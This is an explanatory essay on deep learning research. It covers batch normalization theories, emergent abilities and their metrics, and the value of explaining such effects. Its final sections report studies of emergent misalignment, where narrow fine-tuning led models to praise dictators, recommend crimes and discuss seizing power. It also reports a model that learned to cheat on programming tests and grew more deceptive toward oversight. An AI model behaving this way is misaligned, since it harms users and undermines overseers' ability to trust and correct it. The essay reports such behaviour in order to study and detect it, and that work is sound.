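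The noisy networks trained almost as well as those with ordinary batch normalization. They also did much better than networks without it, even though their layer inputs were less stable than in those networks. If batch normalization worked by keeping the inputs steady, the noise should have removed most of the benefit.

The same noise prevented the unnormalized network from training at all, so large shifts can do harm. In the normalized network, the next normalization layer probably removed some of the noise. But the layers between the noise and that normalization layer still received inputs with unstable means and variances, which Ioffe and Szegedy had blamed for slow training.

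Santurkar and colleagues then tried a definition closer to what the optimizer does. For each layer, they calculated the gradient, which gives the direction and size of the next correction to its parameters. They calculated it again after updating all the earlier layers and took the difference:

internal covariate shift = ‖gradient before the earlier layers change − gradient after‖

By this measure, batch normalization often increased internal covariate shift. The contrast was greatest in networks of 25 purely linear layers. The two gradients were nearly identical throughout training without normalization but almost unrelated with it, yet the normalized networks learned much better.

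Other ways of rescaling the values also worked about as well as batch normalization, even though they made the distributions of layer inputs shift more than in unnormalized networks. Later work on transformers fits this result. Transformers commonly use layer normalization, which rescales the values within a single example instead of across a batch. *Transformers without Normalization* (2025) replaces it with the function γ × tanh(αx) + β, which limits extreme values without computing a mean or variance. According to *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2025), this performs as well as normalization, and a similar function does better on tasks involving images, speech and DNA. These experiments show that large networks can train well without a step that fixes the mean and variance of each layer's inputs, though they don't test batch normalization.

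### A smoother loss

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. The gradient gives the slope of the loss at the current parameters, and each training step relies on that slope staying roughly the same throughout the step. If the slope changes slowly, the optimizer can safely take larger steps.

They moved from various points in training along the direction of the gradient and measured how much the gradient changed. Early in training, it changed by up to nearly a hundred times less in networks with batch normalization. They also proved a result about adding batch normalization after a single layer. If G is the size of the gradient with respect to one unit's values, and σ is the standard deviation of those values, then

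G² with normalization ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (G² without it − two terms that are never negative)

When γ equals σ, the gradient therefore stays the same or shrinks. The proof treats γ and β as constants, although real networks learn them.

This explanation is more specific than the original one, because researchers can measure smoothness and look for it in other methods. The alternative rescaling methods made the loss smoother and sped up training, but a method can do both without one causing the other.

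The most serious objection concerns the loss along the path that training takes. Suppose the loss is ½hx², where x is the only parameter and h is the curvature. With step size η, one step of gradient descent changes x to (1 − ηh)x. If η = 0.1 and h = 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, so x approaches the minimum. If h = 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so x moves farther away. Gradient descent diverges when h exceeds 2/η, which is 20 in this example.

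*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen and colleagues, 2021) reports that the greatest curvature of a network's loss tends to rise during training until it reaches this limit, then stays close to it. This happened with and without batch normalization, so at any given step size the normalized networks did not follow a smoother path, but they still trained faster.

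Cohen and colleagues point out that a graph from Santurkar and colleagues is consistent with this. At a step size of 0.1, the measure of smoothness was around 20 with and without batch normalization, though it fluctuated less with it. Santurkar and colleagues found a large difference in the linear networks, but they measured over a distance 30 times the length of a training step. When Cohen and colleagues measured over the length of one step, the difference disappeared. They accept that smoothness over longer distances may explain why normalized networks tolerate larger steps. Their evidence comes mainly from small networks and from training that uses every example at each step, so it may not apply fully to training with mini-batches.

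Peng, Yu and Yu (2024), in *Re-Thinking the Effectiveness of Batch Normalization and Beyond*, prove that smoothness is only one of three changes that speed up training, along with smaller gradients and gradients that vary less from one mini-batch to the next. In their analysis, ordinary batch normalization produces all three only with units that set negative inputs to zero. They used this result to redesign the normalization step for other kinds of unit, which raised average accuracy by more than 15% with S-shaped sigmoid units and by more than 4% with two other kinds. Researchers had not found what to change for these units through the idea of "internal covariate shift".

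Another theory predicts when batch normalization should fail. Ioffe and Szegedy expected it to improve the flow of gradients through a network, but *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) derives that it makes gradients grow exponentially with depth at the start of training in networks without shortcuts between layers. Very deep networks of this kind should therefore be untrainable with common starting weights, and simulations confirmed this. Adjusting the variance of the starting weights cannot solve the problem.

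A smaller dispute concerns another claim by Santurkar and colleagues, that batch normalization moves the best weights closer to the starting weights. Dannemann and Junike (2025), in *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, give a counterexample with one unit and three training examples. They start the unit at the weights (1, 3), which are already optimal without normalization. If the claim were true, these weights would also be optimal with normalization, but the loss still has a slope there, so they are not. The counterexample disproves the general claim, but it does not establish the title's broader suggestion that batch normalization never improves the starting point, and it has no bearing on smoothness.

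Some recent texts still use the old explanation. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) teaches that batch normalization is meant to resolve internal covariate shift. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) favors the smoothness explanation but calls the two views complementary, which is hard to reconcile with the noise experiment. The technique's usefulness does not depend on why it works, and in 2025 the International Conference on Machine Learning gave Ioffe and Szegedy its Test of Time Award.

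### Emergent abilities

In 2022 Wei and colleagues defined an emergent ability as one that larger language models have and smaller models lack. *Emergence* (2025) quotes their more precise definition for few-shot tasks, under which an ability is emergent if models perform at chance up to a certain scale and well above chance beyond it. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Wei and colleagues also required that nobody could have predicted the improvement by extrapolating from smaller models.

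The definition therefore depends partly on what forecasters know. If someone found a way to predict a jump, the ability would no longer count as emergent, even though the models hadn't changed. The definition also depends on which models exist for comparison. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* describes a hypothetical world in which people used only large models. They would see the same abilities but have no reason to call them emergent.

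*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites studies that use the term differently, calling an ability such as reasoning by analogy emergent because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. A model could acquire such an ability gradually, so evidence for emergence in this sense is not evidence of a jump.

### How a score can create a jump

In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric. Suppose a correct answer is ten tokens long, and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of getting credit is p¹⁰:

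| accuracy per token | chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model with a 0.001 chance of answering each question correctly will probably score zero on 200 questions, but should get about ten right out of 10,000. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that apparent jumps disappeared when they used metrics that give partial credit, or better statistics.

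Unlike the label, this account implies how results should change when the test changes. A model gets half of all two-token answers right when its accuracy per token is 0.71, but it needs 0.93 for ten tokens and 0.993 for a hundred, so the jump in score should come later for longer answers. Some jumps can also be forecast. If a model's error rate per token has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25 as it grew, and each of the next two increases in size halves it again, the score on ten-token answers, which has gone from 0.1% to 6%, should rise to 26% and then 52%.

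Partial credit can be misleading too. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, criticizes token edit distance, which counts the token changes needed to correct an answer. If a model answers 2724 for 4237 + 5487, instead of 9724, it has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. A smooth rise in this metric may therefore hide the fact that smaller models cannot add.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found that most metrics in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, showed no emergent abilities. The survey questions their criterion. Scores of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% from four models would give an emergence score of 8.5, too low to count as emergent, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

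### Jumps that survive a change of metric

If the metric causes every jump, a continuous metric should remove them all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MMLU and C-Eval, two collections of multiple-choice exam questions. Besides accuracy, the researchers measured the probability a model gave to the right choice, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in its probabilities for all the choices. All three began to improve only when the model's pretraining loss, its loss on ordinary text, fell below a threshold.

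This is good evidence against the strongest version of the metric argument, but it does not rule out a smooth improvement in something nobody measured. Answering an exam question may take several steps inside the model. If all of them have to succeed, their probabilities of success multiply, much as token probabilities do in a ten-token answer. The probability of choosing the correct answer could then stay near chance while each step gradually improved. Something similar happens in grokking, where progress measures showed a circuit forming long before the test loss fell.

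The threshold is also only a regularity, because it doesn't explain why a particular loss should be enough. *Large Language Models and Emergence* describes one proposed explanation, in which larger models become predictably better at using the examples in a prompt and, after further training, at following instructions. Many tasks might then become possible at about the same scale without the model acquiring a separate ability for each.

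Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) make a more practical objection in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. Even if the metric argument can explain a jump in performance, the jump still matters because people often care about all-or-nothing results. A program that is 95% correct may not run at all, and a regulator may need to know when a model can complete a dangerous task, whatever its accuracy on each token.

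### Forecasting the jump

Snell and colleagues tried to predict when models would rise above chance using only models that had not yet done so. They described performance with the formula

accuracy = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

where L is the pretraining loss, B is the accuracy before the jump, A is how steeply accuracy rises afterward, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. For example, let B be 25%, A be 100 percentage points per unit of loss, and E be 2.0. A model with a loss of 2.2 then scores 25%, and one with a loss of 1.8 scores 45%.

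The method relies on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a task. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuned models rose above chance at a higher pretraining loss, and so at an earlier stage of development. The more examples they used, the earlier the rise began. This let them estimate E from weak models:

1. They took a series of snapshots from the training of one language model with 3 billion parameters.
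2. They fine-tuned each snapshot on different amounts of data, often only a few hundred examples, and measured its accuracy.
3. They fitted the formula E = k × (log D)^α + C, where D is the number of fine-tuning examples and k, α and C are constants.
4. They extended the curve down to the number of examples in an ordinary few-shot prompt, which gave the loss at which the model should succeed without fine-tuning.

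They tested this on MMLU, school mathematics problems, commonsense questions and grammar judgments. The predicted loss was within 0.1 of the true value on all four. In some cases they could predict the jump from models trained with only a quarter of the computation needed to reach it. But because loss falls slowly as computation grows, an error of 0.1 can mean a considerable difference in the computation required.

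The larger models had already shown the jump on all four tasks, so these were not strictly advance predictions. Snell and colleagues fitted the curve without using the models beyond the jump, which makes the result more convincing than an ordinary fit. But they knew the answers while developing the method and could have chosen a different formula if this one had failed. The method also requires training examples for the task and at least some fine-tuned models that do better than chance, so it is hard to use for an ability that no current model shows any sign of.

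They do not explain why fine-tuning shifts the threshold in this way. The forecast relies on an observed pattern and could fail if future models differ in a way that changes it. Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when induction heads appear has the same weakness.

Chance may limit forecasts even when the method is sound. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes small models trained on addition and tested on longer numbers than those in training. Models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the random choices in training, fell into two clusters, one much better than the other. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

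Suppose the chance of ending up in the better cluster is 10% for small models, 50% for medium ones and 90% for large ones. Average performance over many runs then rises gradually with size. But a company that trains one model of each size will probably see a sudden jump, with luck determining whether it comes at the medium or the large size. The best forecast the company could make for its next model would be the probability that it ends up in the better cluster.

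## Do these explanations matter for models in use?

In 2024, 389 papers at three leading machine learning conferences mentioned double descent, grokking or lottery tickets. (A lottery ticket is a small part of a large network that, trained by itself, would match the accuracy of the whole. Researchers usually have to train the whole network to find one, so the idea has not made training cheaper.) Jeffares and van der Schaar, who counted the papers, doubt that most research of this kind helps the wider field. They argue as follows:

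1. These phenomena rarely appear in practical applications.
2. An explanation built to fit one phenomenon seldom transfers to anything else.
3. The value of research lies in its use.
4. Researchers should therefore use the phenomena to test broad theories of deep learning, and stop treating them as puzzles to solve.

### Rare in practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar restrict their argument to "edge cases", which they define as phenomena that challenge our intuitions without appearing prominently in practice. The claim that these phenomena are not prominent in practice is therefore partly true by selection, but whether double descent and grokking fit the definition is a question of evidence. They mostly do, since standard studies of language models have generally not found double descent, and the clearest cases of grokking come from small artificial tasks. In-context learning does not fit,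 because people rely on it whenever they put examples in a prompt.

An effect can also be rare because engineers already prevent it. Regularization and early stopping often remove the peak in double descent. An engineer who stops using them, or who repeats part of the training text many times, may see the peak, as Hernandez and colleagues did. They might have expected it if they had known the mechanism of double descent and not just that it is rare.

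### Narrow and broad explanations

The second premise draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who objected to adding hypotheses to a theory only to make it agree with an experiment again. Jeffares and van der Schaar give their prime-number theory as an example of such a "narrow ad hoc hypothesis". One absurd example does not show that most published explanations are useless, and Jeffares and van der Schaar do not count how many failed to transfer.

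Explanations of these phenomena have a mixed record. Induction heads were first explained in tiny models. They also matter in much larger models when a pattern repeats, but they account for much less of few-shot learning. The circuit efficiency explanation correctly predicted ungrokking, but it fits poorly with the fading of in-context learning.

It is also hard to tell in advance which explanations are narrow. Rounding errors in the softmax came up in small networks that failed to grok, but a more stable softmax could be useful elsewhere because the function is a standard part of classifiers and language models. Jeffares and van der Schaar themselves list it among the valuable by-products of grokking research, along with progress measures. From double descent research, they list a method for setting a different learning rate in each layer, new measures of model complexity, and a reassessment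 of what memorization contributes to learning. From lottery ticket research, they list ideas that helped people store parameters in fewer bits and fine-tune only a small share of them.

They conclude that most of the practical value came from by-products, not from solving the puzzles. But some of those by-products came from attempts to solve a puzzle. For example, Nanda and colleagues could define their progress measures only because they had worked out one small network's algorithm in detail. Discouraging narrow work could therefore prevent some of the broader results.

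### Judging research by its use

Jeffares and van der Schaar cite a survey of machine learning papers by Birhane and colleagues (2022) as evidence that the field already values usefulness. The survey found that 96% of the papers appealed to performance and over half mentioned real-world applications. This is evidence of what researchers say they value, but it doesn't establish that they should value it.

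One objection is that some research needs no purpose beyond curiosity. Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that few people in deep learning are driven by curiosity alone, and say they only want researchers to think more about practical impact. This limited request makes their position easier to accept but also weaker, because a researcher could agree and carry on as before.

Another objection is that nobody can know beforehand which theories will be useful. They answer that a noisy estimate is better than a random one, and that funding bodies and researchers make such estimates all the time. That is true, but a noisier estimate justifies a smaller change. A weak guess may justify moving some effort toward a promising project, but not abandoning all the others.

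Their practical advice does not depend on settling these questions. They recommend registering predictions before an experiment, reporting negative results and comparing rival explanations directly. Such comparisons could be especially useful in research on grokking, where several theories imply that stronger weight decay shortens the delay. Another experiment that confirms this does little to decide between them.

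### A physics of training

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe a broad theory, which they call learning mechanics, that might be tested on such phenomena. It would start from the equations of training and predict overall quantities, such as how a network's performance changes as it learns. They admit that people still train networks mostly by methods found through trial and error, but they point to some practical successes, including formulas that help developers divide a computing budget and rules for carrying over settings from a small model to a large one.

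Simon and colleagues want the theory to make unambiguous quantitative predictions that simple, repeatable experiments can check. They also prefer accurate predictions of what typically happens to guarantees about the worst case. Barron and colleagues' formula for how confident a network becomes under weight decay comes close to this standard, because they derived it and then matched it to measurements. The exponential law relating parameter norm to grokking time is just as precise, but Truong and colleagues measured its exponent without deriving it. Simon and colleagues accept such empirical laws, but want them eventually explained from first principles.

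They expect learning mechanics to work alongside mechanistic interpretability, the study of the circuits and features inside trained networks. They compare interpretability to biology and learning mechanics to physics. Research on induction heads includes both kinds of work. Elhage and colleagues identified the two attention heads in the circuit and what each does, which a researcher needs to know to disable it. Muşat and colleagues derived how long a simplified transformer takes to form the circuit, which a researcher needs to know to predict when it will appear.

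Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to break down in many "small-scale, handcrafted, or otherwise special cases", and accept this in exchange for a simple account of realistic networks. Grokking on modular arithmetic is arguably such a case. If a broad theory failed to explain it, Jeffares and van der Schaar could count that as evidence against the theory, while Simon and colleagues could say that the theory was never meant to apply there.

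The two views are compatible if theorists say where a theory applies before anyone tests it. Simon and colleagues want something similar, a theory that is explicit about its limits. Excluding grokking only after a theory has failed to explain it would be the kind of ad hoc repair that Popper criticized.

### Emergent misalignment

Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that even a narrow explanation can be valuable when a phenomenon matters in practice. Emergent misalignment may be one such phenomenon. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators, recommended crimes and gave other malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. A model is misaligned when it pursues harmful or unintended ends, and "emergent" here means that narrow training produces broad behavior, not that the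 behavior jumps with model size.

The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that 20% of the answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of the answers to 48 questions that the researchers had chosen in advance. The broad misbehavior largely disappeared when they presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, so the code alone could not explain it.

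It is less clear how often this happens outside experiments. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, mainly in model families with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping the fine-tuning early usually avoided it and preserved over 90% of the performance on the intended task. But Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues produced it in all four of their models, which had 7 to 27 billion parameters (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, 17% to 35% of the answers were misaligned. The training data and how misalignment is measured evidently matter as well as size.

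The overall rate of misalignment also doesn't show how a model misbehaves. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets and reports that models with the same rate can misbehave in different ways. One might mainly give dangerous advice while another mainly talks about seizing power, though both are called "emergent misalignment."

### Persona features

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Theirs had 2.1 million. They then narrowed these down:

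1. They measured how active each feature was on 44 test questions, before and after fine-tuning on bad data.
2. They kept the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most.
3. They added each of these to the original model's internal state, which is called steering, and checked whether its answers became misaligned.
4. They selected the ten features with the strongest effects, and confirmed that subtracting them made misaligned models behave better.

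The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others respond to sarcasm or satirical bad advice.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the characters who would give them, because this makes those answers more probable and so lowers the loss. These characters also behave badly in other situations, so the model does too. This would fit the security-course experiment, since a responsible teacher might also write insecure code for a class.

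Experiments on other models support the causal part of this account. In one of Vetter and colleagues' models, steering with a single feature made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Randomly chosen features from the same list had almost no effect. But only a fifth of the features the researchers had picked as likely causes produced misalignment, and how much a feature's activity had increased did not predict whether it would.

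Nadaf identified the relevant part of a 14-billion-parameter model's internal state before any harmful fine-tuning. He had the model process the same answers twice, first as the words of someone reckless and then as the words of someone cautious, and recorded the directions in which its internal state differed. When he removed these directions throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Removing the same number of random directions made no difference. However, the intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in its training data. This is weaker evidence than if the model had learned that behavior without becoming misaligned more broadly.

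*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the persona account may be more correlational than mechanistic. The steering experiments go beyond correlation, because they change the supposed cause and observe the effect. But the account is still incomplete, like the one for function vectors. It identifies features that control the behavior but doesn't show how a feature leads to a particular answer.

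### Detection and repair

The toxic persona feature could reveal a problem that ordinary tests missed. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the data was subtly wrong health advice, or when 75% was insecure code. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

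The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on programming problems. This model scored zero on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature's activity was therefore a useful warning of behavior that the researchers had not used to find it.

The misalignment was easy to repair: a model fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time after further fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code. Using 120 examples of correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5%. The persona account helps to explain why advice from an unrelated field works. But understanding the mechanism matters more for early detection than for repair, because anyone could have tried this remedy without knowing about the features.

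Wang and colleagues note that their case was fairly easy. They already knew what misbehavior to look for, had questions that brought it out, and compared the model before and after brief fine-tuning. An unknown problem in a model trained for months could be much harder to find.

### Predicting which data cause it

Developers would find it more useful to know before training whether a dataset will cause misalignment. If the persona account is right, text that strongly activates the harmful features should be more likely to cause it. To test this, Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web pages by how strongly they activated such features. The top pages included descriptions of villains and stories about domination and control.

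Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably produce misalignment, even after the researchers turned them into answers to suitable questions. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a model that also answered incoherently about a third of the time. The researchers then had a language model write new questions and answers based on the same pages. In the same model, these produced misalignment in up to 10.4% of answers, with much less incoherence. With the same training settings, questions and answers based on random pages produced 4.0%. The features therefore helped to find harmful content, but whether that content caused misalignment also depended on how it was written.

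Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written style made the difference. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that machine-written text is not essential. They fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, and the models became broadly misaligned. The most downvoted answers had a stronger effect, but even the most upvoted answers had some. The persona account does not obviously predict this, since good chemistry answers should not strengthen a villainous persona. Zhang and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can also make a model forget some of its earlier safety training, which may partly explain the result.

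If harmful personas come from the original training text, changing that text might protect a model. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) changed the text about AI in models' training data. The models behaved better at first, but all of them still became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice, so good behavior before fine-tuning doesn't guarantee that a model will stay aligned afterward. The persona account could still be right, because the models could have learned about villains from text unrelated to AI.

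Other researchers try to forecast the effects of data without identifying particular personas. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average a model's internal states over a dataset, add that average to the model's state before training it on the data, and observe how its answers change. For data that secretly encouraged a preference for pandas, they predicted that the preference would rise from 13% to 26%, and it rose to 30% after training. For New York City, they predicted a rise from 76% to 83%, but the preference fell to 3%. They also tried adding the average at a range of strengths and reported the best result, so even the close match for pandas is weak evidence that the method can forecast.

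Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, ran a larger test with 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. They scored each forecasting method by how often it gave a higher probability to a case in which fine-tuning caused a failure than to a case in which it did not. Guessing would score 50%, and leading language models, asked directly, scored between 48% and 65%.

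Chen and colleagues' own method reached 80% on new models and datasets. It relies mainly on an AI system's rating of how strongly the examples in a dataset push toward any kind of misbehavior. They based this rating on the finding that a broad persona matters more than the topic of the training data. Datasets with higher ratings did cause more kinds of failure. This result is encouraging for the persona account, but it does not test the features, because the method does not examine the model's internals. Other theories could also predict this result.

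Developers can also use features to examine ordinary training data. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) compared the features of preferred and rejected answers in a dataset for shaping a model's behavior, to see what a model might learn besides the intended lesson. They found, among other problems, that training on one widely used dataset made a model easier to trick into ignoring its safeguards. They reduced unwanted effects by removing examples or adjusting the reward for particular features.

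It is harder to show that forecasts lead to safer models. Chen and colleagues used theirs to remove suspicious examples from a collection of ordinary conversations before fine-tuning four models. On multiple-choice questions, fine-tuning on the filtered data added less misalignment than fine-tuning on the unfiltered data. In longer simulated conversations with one of the models, the difference was too small to be sure of. A developer could reasonably use such forecasts to decide which data to inspect first, but would still need to test the model after training.
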